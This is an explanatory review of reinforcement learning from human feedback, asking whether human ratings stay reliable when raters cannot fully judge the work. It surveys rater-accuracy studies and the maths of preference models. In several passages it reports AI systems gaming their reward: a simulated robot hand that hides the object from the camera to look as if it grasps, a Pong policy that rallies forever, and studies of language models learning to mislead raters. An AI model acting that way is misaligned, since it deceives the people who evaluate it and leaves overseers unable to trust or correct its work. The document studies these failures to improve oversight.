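# Can human ratings of an AI system's behaviour be a reliable training target when the rater cannot fully judge the work?

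## How do human ratings become a training target, and what would make them reliable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of how the systems behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, earning points from a formula that its designers wrote beforehand, called the reward function. This works well for games, which already have scores, but much less well for cleaning a table or summarising a report, because nobody knows how to write the formula. In RLHF, the points come instead from people who rate what the system did, and training pushes the system towards behaviour they would rate highly.

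The idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback predates the term. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to two research groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to infer a system's goal from people's preferences between behaviours. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the central method for finetuning the leading language models of that time. Developers also rely on human judgement outside training. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

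Training on human ratings makes sense because, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming*, people can often recognise a good result more easily than they can define one. This is not equally true of every task. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but judging a program takes expertise. Someone who cannot program can still say which of two programs looks better, but whether training on that judgement produces better programs depends on how it is converted into a reward.

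### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, describes the version of this process that most later work copies. The system in training, called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing actions, attempts a task repeatedly. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the full record of what the system did, such as a robot's movements, an agent's commands or the text of an answer. A person, called the rater, scores some of these trajectories, or short clips of them, or says which of two is better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from these judgements to predict what raters would say about trajectories they have not seen. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the return of its trajectories, meaning the total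 reward that the reward model predicts for them. The rater judges some of the changed policy's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

Training uses a reward model because people cannot watch and rate everything the policy does, which can run to thousands of hours of simulated experience. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) estimates that the rater in the 2017 system reviewed only about 0.1% of the policy's behaviour. Nearly all the reward used to train the policy is therefore a prediction of human opinion. Kaufmann and colleagues list some advantages of using a reward model: engineers can test it on its own, and trajectories that nobody has rated still help to train the policy.

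Raters can score trajectories one at a time or compare two. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people compare more consistently than they score. A comparison produces only a choice, so the choices have to be converted into numbers that the training algorithm can use.

### From comparisons to a reward

Take two trajectories A and B with returns G(A) and G(B). The usual assumption is that a rater prefers A with probability

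$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(G(A)-G(B)))}$$

Here β is a positive number that measures how closely the rater's choices follow the difference in return. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) calls it a "rationality" parameter. With β near zero, the rater chooses almost at random, and with a very large β, the rater almost always picks the trajectory with the higher return. The formula goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and it works like chess Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses it to model comparisons.

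Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to returns. If raters prefer A with probability p, then

$$G(A)-G(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose β = 1 and raters prefer A 75% of the time. The odds are three to one, so the difference in return is ln 3, about 1.1. A 90% preference gives ln 9, about 2.2, and an even split gives zero. With β = 2, the same 75% preference would give a difference of only 0.55. Comparisons determine only the product of β and the difference, and they leave the zero point of the scale undetermined. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to a standard mean and spread.

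The 75% can be estimated without showing the same pair to many people. Training fits a single reward function to all the comparisons at once, finding the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, so each comparison also affects the estimates for similar pairs. In the 2017 system, a "tie" counted as half a vote for each side, and the data excluded pairs that the rater could not compare.

Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the formula to account for rater error, assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the predicted preference never rises above 95%, however large the difference. An observed preference of 75% then implies a difference of about 1.25 instead of 1.1, because some of the minority votes are now treated as random answers. They made this change because people make some mistakes even when the better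 clip is obvious, whereas the plain formula predicts almost no mistakes when the difference is large. They report no measurement to support the 10% figure.

The assumption covers careless errors, which fall on both sides and so add noise to the ratings without biasing them. The formula has no term for a rater who consistently favours the worse trajectory. If three in four raters prefer a trajectory because they cannot see its flaw, the formula gives it a return 1.1 higher than the other, just as it would if the trajectory really were better.

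### What the 2017 experiments showed

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues took tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the policy, and used it only to measure the result. Eight tasks involved simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and seven were Atari games. Most raters were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell", taking three to five seconds on average. Each robotics task used 700 human comparisons and each game used 5,500, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

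On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Compared with an artificial rater that always picked the clip with the higher score, human comparisons were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a robot called Ant, where people did better. Raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this was more useful than the bonus for standing upright in the original formula.

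Results were more uneven in the games. In Enduro, a driving game, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, and the policy did better than one trained with the same type of algorithm on the game's own score. In Qbert, the policy trained with human raters never got past the first level, although the one trained with the artificial rater learned the game. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. All the results with human raters come from single runs, so the differences between tasks are somewhat uncertain.

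The best-known result came from a task with no existing score to compare with. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience meanwhile, and that a reward the team spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier flip. The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what they wanted and could tell from a second or two of video whether the robot had done it.

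According to the paper's appendix, the original scores for the robotics tasks subtracted points for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Torque does not show on video, so the researchers removed the penalty before they began. That was fair in a study of learning from preferences, since raters' preferences cannot depend on what they cannot see. But it limits what the close match between ratings and scores shows, because the scores no longer included the part that raters could not see.

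The gripper case shows what can happen when the invisible part stays in. According to OpenAI, a simulated robot had the task of grasping an object, and raters judged it from video. Instead of grasping, the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object. On a flat image this looks like a grasp. Raters approved, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and the policy settled on the behaviour that earned it. Nothing here requires a wish to deceive, or any representation of the rater at all. The team then added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could estimate depth, and this dealt with the problem. (Later retellings, including the one by Krakovna and colleagues, credit the case to the 2017 paper, but it appears only in the announcement. The announcement gives no figures for how often the trick occurred or how well the robot grasped afterwards.)

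The repair was easy because the raters already knew what a grasp was and only needed to see depth to judge one.

### What goes into a rating

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that also apply to the gripper case. The oracle reward is what one truly wants the system to achieve. The human reward is the rating that people actually give, usually under time pressure. The training reward is the cheap automatic substitute, typically a reward model, that the policy trains on. The oracle reward corresponds to "true quality" in the following sections, which means how well a trajectory serves what the rater wants, as the rater would judge it with full information, skill and time.

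Errors can enter at either step between these quantities. In the gripper case the ratings were wrong, and the reward model may have predicted them perfectly. Leike and colleagues describe a failure at the other step. When they stopped collecting feedback early in training on the game Pong, the policy reached situations that no rater had judged, and the reward model overestimated their reward. The policy ended up hitting the ball back and forth forever instead of trying to win. A person watching would have seen at once that something was wrong.

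Wen and colleagues measured how the three rewards were related for computer programs. The oracle reward was whether a program passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The human reward was the verdict of a programming student who had ten minutes to judge the program. The training reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that students mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own. The oracle reward correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. The training reward correlated with them at 0.59, nearly as well as two humans correlated with each other (0.63), so an engineer who checked it only against human ratings would have found little wrong with it.

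A rating also combines a judgement about what the rater wants, which is hers to make, with a judgement about whether the work provides it, which she can get wrong. Imagine a client choosing between two designs for a footbridge she has commissioned. She prefers the slender one because she likes how it looks, and nobody can correct her on that. She also wants the bridge to carry a crowd, and she decides how much to pay for extra strength. But whether the slender design will carry a crowd depends on loads and steel, and she may be mistaken about that. Her preference for the slender design combines both kinds of judgement, and the reward model receives only the preference.

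Sometimes someone other than the rater decides what is wanted. The contractors in 2017 worked from somebody else's description of the goal, and any departure from it was an error even if it reflected their own taste.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a small formal example of how ratings mix a rater's goals with their beliefs. A robot on a grid should reach a treasure as fast as possible. One clip ends with the robot at the left edge, and the other shows it making progress along the grid. A rater will prefer the first clip if they believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. If the grid does not wrap around, the rater's goal is fine but their belief is false. A learning method that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct will then infer that the rater values the left edge for its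 own sake.

Their remedy is to treat the score behind each choice as the sum of two parts, the reward earned within the clip and the rater's estimate of what will follow. They prove that, under two consistency assumptions, any such split that fits a person's preferences recovers the person's goals even when the estimates of the future are wrong. In chess, for example, a learner could work out that a rater who keeps favouring clips in which the opponent loses a queen cares only about winning. This helps with mistaken beliefs about what comes next, but the proof assumes that the rater correctly perceives what happened in the clip, so it does not cover a rater who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp.

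Raters' beliefs about what a system can do affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one well away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and disastrous if it does not, so the right preference depends on how well the car will drive after training, which the rater has to guess. In the paper's study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities produced a statistically significant shift in their preferences.

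It can be impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a disagreement comes from a rater's preferences or from misperception. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which trains on scores instead of comparisons, found that people often gave different scores to trajectories with similar returns under the benchmark's own reward. The paper interprets this as a sign of human preferences that the benchmark leaves out. That may be right, but misperception would produce the same pattern.

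### How a rater can fall short

There are at least four ways in which a rater can be in the client's position, and they call for different remedies.

Part of the trajectory may be hidden from the rater. This was the problem in the gripper and torque examples, and it also occurs whenever a rater reads a software agent's final summary but never sees the commands it ran. Showing the rater more solves the problem if someone knows what to show. A later section treats this case mathematically.

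A rater can also see everything and still not understand it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that were doing programming work. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks while their success at finding defects varied a great deal, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed which verdicts to distrust. More screens and logs would not obviously have helped them the way white lines helped the raters of the gripper.

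A rater may understand the work but lack the time to judge it properly. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which is several thousand words. Casper and colleagues point out that raters often earn a fixed sum per item, which gives them a reason to hurry, and that a rater with no time to look at something in effect cannot see it. Paying for more of the raters' time could in principle solve this, but the cost grows with the length of the work, and the work that people give AI agents has been getting longer.

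Finally, the consequences of a behaviour may come after the rating. Whether a chess position at the end of a clip is good depends on moves that nobody has played yet. The 2017 instructions tried to keep out such guesses by telling raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, but this may not be enough. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) questions the standard assumption that a preference reflects only the reward inside the clip. It found that real preferences were better explained by a model in which raters consider how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions, which requires a view of what those decisions lead to. A rater can form such a view of a robot that is about to fall over, but the outcome of business advice or a change to a large codebase may not be known for months.

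Casper and colleagues divide such difficulties into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which it could not. They class hidden information and careless mistakes as tractable. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time. They note that the line between the two groups is not sharp.

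### Two standards of reliability

Calling ratings "reliable" can mean two things, and much confusion comes from evidence for one passing as evidence for the other.

Ratings are reliable as a measurement if they track true quality on behaviour that already exists. To test this, one can have people rate examples of that behaviour and compare their ratings with a better judgement from another source. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) did this with 214 clips of simulated robots from 17 tasks. People's ratings of how far the robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark's own score at 0.83 (a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order throughout). Agreement was highest on simple tasks that are easy to judge by eye, and lower where the score depended on speed, which people estimate poorly from video.

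A check of this kind is only as reliable as the judgement the ratings are compared with. On one set of humanoid tasks in the same study, the benchmark rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that raters did not accept as walking or crawling, and the raters were arguably right. For work beyond the raters' skill, finding a trustworthy reference is usually the hard part of the experiment.

Ratings are a reliable target if they still track true quality after a policy has trained to score well on them. Ratings that are accurate at first can fail this test, because training changes the behaviour that raters see. Early in training, a robot hand that covers the object on screen may well be close to grasping it, so a rater who goes by appearance will be right fairly often. But training reinforces whatever earns approval. If hovering in front of the camera is easier than grasping, hovering becomes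 common, and the same rater is now mostly wrong. Wen and colleagues raise the general worry that human approval becomes a less accurate evaluation once training optimises for it.

The standard defence is to keep collecting feedback throughout training, and it helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start instead, they got much worse results, one of which was endless rallies in Pong. With fresh comparisons, raters see odd new behaviour and mark it down, and the reward model adjusts. But this only works for faults that raters notice. Raters given more comparisons from the original camera view would have kept approving of the hovering hand, and the researchers had to change the picture to stop it.

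## How accurately do people judge work beyond their expertise?

Ratings that start out wrong are unlikely to improve once a policy trains on them, so it helps to know how accurate they are beforehand. Several studies have compared ordinary raters with people who had more knowledge, more time or a way to test the answer. This section covers unaided judgement, where the rater may have a search engine but no AI assistant.

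### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether the tone of an answer changes how many mistakes people find in it. The researchers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by five language models. The models had hidden instructions to write in a certain style, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. The raters checked each text for seven types of error and were asked to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of texts and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. The three researchers also carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves to provide a better standard.

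The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, leaving out texts in which the model refused the task.

| Style of the text | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found far fewer errors than the researchers did. More worryingly, they found the most errors in cautious texts and the fewest in assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. (Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.) If the crowdworkers had missed four errors in five regardless of style, they would still have ranked the three styles correctly, and a reward model could have learned something useful from their ratings. Because they ranked the styles in the wrong order, a reward model trained on their verdicts would give the highest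 scores to the style with the most mistakes.

The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. The researchers' column is based on 300 texts, only about 60 for each of the five styles. The researchers read carefully but were not specialists in the subjects, and they acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The study also combined the crowdworkers' marks by majority, so an error that only one rater in four noticed counted as absent, and some raters may have been more observant than the table suggests.

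In a first experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in a text that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly scored it below the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and then find errors to match it. If so, asking raters about accuracy separately does not guarantee that their answers will be independent of their view of overall quality.

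A different group of raters in the same experiment gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing the task lowered this score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less, even though other crowdworkers had spotted these errors. Raters also preferred longer texts, until the texts became repetitive. In the second experiment, overall quality correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity of language at 0.53. Good texts may simply sound more assured, as the researchers point out, so these correlations alone do not prove a bias. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is better evidence of one.

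### Programmers judging answers about code

Raters with relevant training do not necessarily judge well either. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people with programming backgrounds to judge answers to real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. Eleven were students and one was a software engineer. They had three to eight years of experience, and eight described themselves as proficient. For each question, they saw an accepted human answer and an identically formatted one from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They could search the web and run the code, but not look up the original page or ask ChatGPT.

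Each participant had 20 minutes and got through five questions on average, or about two minutes per answer. The standard they were measured against came from two of the researchers, who had labelled 517 ChatGPT answers sentence by sentence, comparing them with the accepted answers, tutorials and official documentation. This took about 216 hours, or roughly 25 minutes per answer.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained misinformation. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions (63%) incorrectly, so when participants chose ChatGPT over a human, they chose a wrong answer at least as often as if they had picked among its answers at random. With only about 60 comparisons, the gap between 63% and 77% means little, but there is no sign that participants filtered out the errors. Their preferences still carried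 some information, since they chose the human answer about two times in three.

The study cannot separate lack of skill from lack of time. Most participants could presumably have found more errors in 25 minutes than in two. A company that pays raters for each item gets judgements closer to the two-minute ones.

### Experts and non-experts on the same material

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines a skill that many people believe they have. It had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate the same conversations on qualities such as validating the other person's emotions or dismissing them. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker found it validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

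The 48% includes every conversation that at least one crowdworker misread, so it overstates how often an individual crowdworker was wrong, and it would rise if more crowdworkers rated each conversation. It still shows that non-experts can mistake a fault for its opposite, which damages a reward more than overlooking the fault does.

Self-declared expertise can fail to identify the people who judge a task best. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a study in which people judged whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, and those who had not were right 69.0% of the time. A local group of students with a background in the subject reached 80.8%. According to the paper, Prolific's description of "English language" expertise may not have made clear that it meant linguistics. The task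 did not involve AI output, but anyone who recruits raters by self-declared expertise could have the same problem.

Two raters can also mark a similar number of errors without marking the same ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the errors in machine-generated summaries. In one batch, the first person marked 176 errors and the second marked 154. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap between their marks was 0.20 by a strict count and 0.34 by a lenient one. In another batch, it was 0.11 and 0.28. We cannot tell from these scores whether each person missed most of what the other found or they had different ideas of what an error is.

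### Do reward models already judge better than non-experts?

A reward model trained on better data might already be more accurate than non-experts. Gehrmann (2025) claims in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that this is true in many cases, both for reward models and for the automatic metrics that researchers use to score text, and that only the highest-quality human annotations can improve such models further. This is a position paper that makes the accuracy claim in one sentence and does not test it. Gehrmann cites three works for the claim, including *Skywork-Reward* (2024) and *Cheems* (2025), which are both about building reward models.

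One of his own experiments shows how hard it would be to test. He had several language models decide whether a summary was supported by the article it came from, using human judgements from SEAHORSE, a large benchmark, as the standard. The models matched the human label between 70% and 74% of the time, about as often as two human raters match each other (73%). Because the human label counts as correct by definition, a model that caught an error the rater had overlooked would be marked wrong. Labels from ordinary raters therefore cannot show that a model is better than ordinary raters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, which could come from greater accuracy or from a shared bias.

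*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing only how well different groups agree, without treating anyone's labels as the truth. On text-labelling tasks, language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders consistently less. The crowdworkers labelled only 20 texts, half easy and half difficult, and the study blocked copying and pasting to stop them from using a chatbot. These results support Gehrmann's claim for crowdworkers and routine labelling, but they concern general-purpose models, not reward models.

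Results differ for labels that are harder to define. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied sentences that express an evaluation, and found agreement too low to treat either the human or the machine labels as reliable training data. The paper concludes that someone has to check for every new task whether a model outperforms trained non-experts. That seems right, so a developer who wants to know whether the reward model judges better than the raters still needs experts to judge at least a sample. If the model does judge better, further ratings from the same people could train it to repeat their mistakes.

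### Long transcripts

Most of the work in these studies was short enough to read in a few minutes. Conversations with chatbots can be much longer, and records of an AI agent's work can be longer still. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in 100,000 English-language conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They first read samples themselves and found difficult analytical questions, complex code that needed debugging, switches between languages, and references that required specific pop-culture knowledge. They concluded that reviewing one transcript thoroughly can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance.

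Work is hard to judge partly because it can cover many subjects. Rating a single answer about tax law requires knowing tax law, but rating a long session requires competence in everything that comes up in it. Each new subject makes it more likely that some part of the session lies outside the rater's knowledge.

Potts and Sudhof used AI models to label the conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, which did the final labelling, found a failure in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 79% of those failures and gave a clear sign in 12%. The remaining 9% were mixed. A company that relies on complaints to find bad answers would therefore miss most of them.

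The 79% counts failures that users did not complain about, including some they may have noticed. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and many of these users may have seen the problem and left without complaining. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of silent failures falls to 50%. The figures therefore do not support the idea that length itself hides failures. That idea rests on the two researchers' experience of trying to read the transcripts.

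Full transcripts were difficult even for the AI labellers. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the raw conversations, they agreed on whether there was a failure, and what kind, in 86% of cases. Agreement rose to 94% when both worked from a short report of signals that models had already extracted, such as the user expressing frustration. Some of that gain probably comes from giving both models the same report, and any mistake in the report would be passed on to both.

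Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so nobody could object to them. The exercise suggests that the errors in the 2023 studies are now much less common, at least by an AI model's count. It doesn't show whether raters would find the remaining errors easier to spot.

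### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

The obvious remedy for inaccurate non-experts is to hire experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages from people in difficulty, without knowing which model had written which reply. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using detailed written descriptions of the scores. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

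The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Ratings vary for several reasons: the replies differ in quality, some raters are stricter than others, and there is a remainder made up of particular disagreements and inconsistency. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the replies:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}$$

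An ICC of 1 would mean that the raters all gave each reply the same score. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what an AI system can do. On that factor, less than 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores for that factor raises the ICC only to 0.22. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, it would take 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.60, the convention's threshold for good agreement.

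A low ICC does not always mean strong disagreement. If the replies are all about equally good, even small differences between raters will outweigh the differences between replies. That may partly explain the low ICC here, since average scores were fairly high, from 3.64 for the strictest psychiatrist to 4.19 for the most lenient. But the raw scores show that the psychiatrists clearly disagreed on boundaries. The strictest psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Of the 170 replies that Rater A scored as 4, Rater C scored 163 as 2.

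The psychiatrists disagreed considerably about every type of risk, and somewhat more about the most dangerous subjects. The paper measures disagreement by how far the ratings deviate from one another, in points on the five-point scale. Disagreement was 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal ideation and 0.566 for those that might support self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for replies about ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but, at 0.14 points, not large. The paper's abstract states that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, which is nearly right, but the figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

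### Missing a fact and holding a different standard

Interviews after the ratings showed that Raters A and C disagreed about boundaries because they differed on whether a reply needed a disclaimer, though both could see whether it contained one. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI system and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeking professional help.

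The psychiatrists' disagreement is a different kind of problem from the one in the 2023 studies. A crowdworker who accepts a false claim in a product description has made an error, and would presumably change the rating on seeing the correct specification. Raters A and C have made no such error. They want different things from the reply, so no further information about it would bring Rater C round to Rater A's view. More expertise would therefore improve only the crowdworker's rating.

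One sentence in the instructions, stating whether a reply must contain an explicit disclaimer, would probably have removed most of the gap on boundaries. Jafari and colleagues argue that more practice or discussion would not resolve such differences, and that pushing experts to converge would measure group conformity instead of independent judgement, but for boundaries this goes further than the evidence. Clearer instructions had a similar effect when Kabir and colleagues labelled ChatGPT's answers about code. Their agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after they merged redundant labels and sharpened vague ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A sentence about disclaimers would not show that Rater A or Rater C was right. Somebody would have to decide what the system should do and write it down, and the psychiatrists would then be measuring whether it did so.

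Other disagreements in the study do concern facts, but ones that no rater could have known. For example, raters could not know whether a reassuring reply would lead someone to put off treatment for years, because the study had no real users. One psychiatrist explained that she had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and that a colleague might imagine someone else.

 

Psychiatrists find outcomes such as suicide hard to predict even when they see the patient in person, so on these questions experts are also judging beyond their expertise. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

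The study had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each rated every reply once, so the study cannot show how often they would have disagreed with their own earlier scores. Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that experts can disagree with each other in this way, and ask for other panels to repeat the study before anyone generalises from it.

### When raters go wrong, and whether they know it

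Raters are most likely to go wrong when work takes much longer to check than to read. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed well about whether a model had refused a request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), which anyone can see at a glance. They agreed less well about factual errors (0.64), because they had to look up the facts. Code can be slow to check by reading but quick to check by running. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, and suggest this is because users in that field are often experts who can verify an answer and are inclined to object.

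Raters are more likely to misjudge work when its surface features are misleading, as confident wording was in 2023. Vague criteria also cause problems. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* reports that its researchers struggled to assess the labels they collected because they did not know which words the annotators were reacting to. The paper recommends having annotators mark the expression behind each label. This would also help show whether a rater missed something or applied a different standard.

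Raters' mistakes would matter less if raters could tell when they were likely to make them. The evidence on this is thin but discouraging. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the confidence of people overseeing coding agents did not predict whether they succeeded. The crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English did no better than those who didn't.

Disagreement between raters is a reasonable sign that a case is ambiguous, and a single rater can't provide it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowdworkers' labels were more divided on the texts that had also divided the human coders. But disagreement can't reveal an error that everyone misses, as can happen when all the raters trust the same confident sentence. Agreement of 0.64 on factual errors is good by the usual standards, yet raters recruited in the same way later overlooked most of the errors that the researchers found.

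The psychiatrists were better at recognising what they did not know. One said that "there's no blood test for a good response". But they expressed these doubts in interviews, after each had entered 2,880 scores on a form that accepted only a number from 1 to 5. A "can't tell" button, like the one in the 2017 system, can keep judgments that raters are unsure about out of the reward model's training data, but it does not filter out the mistakes they make confidently.

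## Which rating errors average out, and which does the reward model learn?

A developer can collect several ratings for each pair of answers and go with the majority. Suppose 25 people compare two answers independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 people it will be right about 98% of the time. But suppose the worse answer has a flaw that is easy to miss, so each person has only a 40% chance of picking the better one. A majority of 25 will then be right about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

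Random error differs from one judgement to the next, so it shrinks when a developer averages many judgements. Systematic error skews judgements in the same direction for a whole class of trajectories, such as all answers with a certain kind of flaw. Averaging doesn't remove it, and with more ratings the reward model learns it more firmly.

As the first section showed, the comparison formula turns a shared mistake into a higher return. With β = 1, the flawed answer ends up 0.41 ahead, and more ratings only make that figure more precise. Training on the majority verdicts of 25-person panels widens the gap to 1.7, because about 85% of the labels for such pairs will favour the flawed answer.

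### How much noise a reward model can absorb

Random errors can cancel even when each trajectory has only one rater. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (January 2026), eight participants scored clips of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They chose their own scales of 4 to 12 levels. The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, using 100 of that person's ratings, so one person's mistakes could not offset another's.

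People often gave different scores to trajectories with similar returns, as the first section mentioned. Yet policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings, which followed the benchmark's own returns exactly. The averaging happened across clips. A reward model has to fit one function to all 100 ratings, so a single over-generous score has little influence if the scores for similar clips are sound. (This is one reason why a trained model can outperform the people who labelled its data, which a later section discusses.)

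The paper's appendix works out what its method learns from noisy ratings. Training minimises the squared difference between a trajectory's rating c and the rank R that the reward model predicts for it. If μ is the average rating that the trajectory would receive, the expected value of this difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-c)^2\right] = (R-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(c)$$

Training can change only the first term, so the reward model learns the average rating. It ranks trajectories correctly if better ones get higher ratings on average, even if individual ratings are often wrong. If raters give a poor trajectory a higher average rating than a good one, the reward model learns the wrong order.

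The study provides little evidence about the effect of missing expertise, because the tasks required almost none. Anyone can see whether an arm has reached a red target. The instructions also described good and bad behaviour in order of quality, and participants practised beforehand and could skip clips they were unsure about. Seven of the eight participants gave AI or another area of computing as their field. Their scores varied, but they would not all have mistaken the same kind of fault for a merit.

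### What ideal comparisons would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ratings could reveal under ideal conditions. It assumes that raters see each trajectory in full, that their errors follow the comparison formula exactly with a known β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. Comparisons of whole trajectories then determine every trajectory's return, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which trajectory is better.

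Raters who err more often on close calls reveal more than raters who never err, because the frequency of their errors shows how much better one option is than another. If raters always prefer A to B and B to C, we learn the order but not whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. That difference determines whether a policy should choose a certain B or a gamble with even chances of A and C.

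Even ideal comparisons do not determine the reward in situations that no trajectory in the training environment can reach. If the finished system encounters such a situation, its reward there depends on how the reward model happens to extrapolate.

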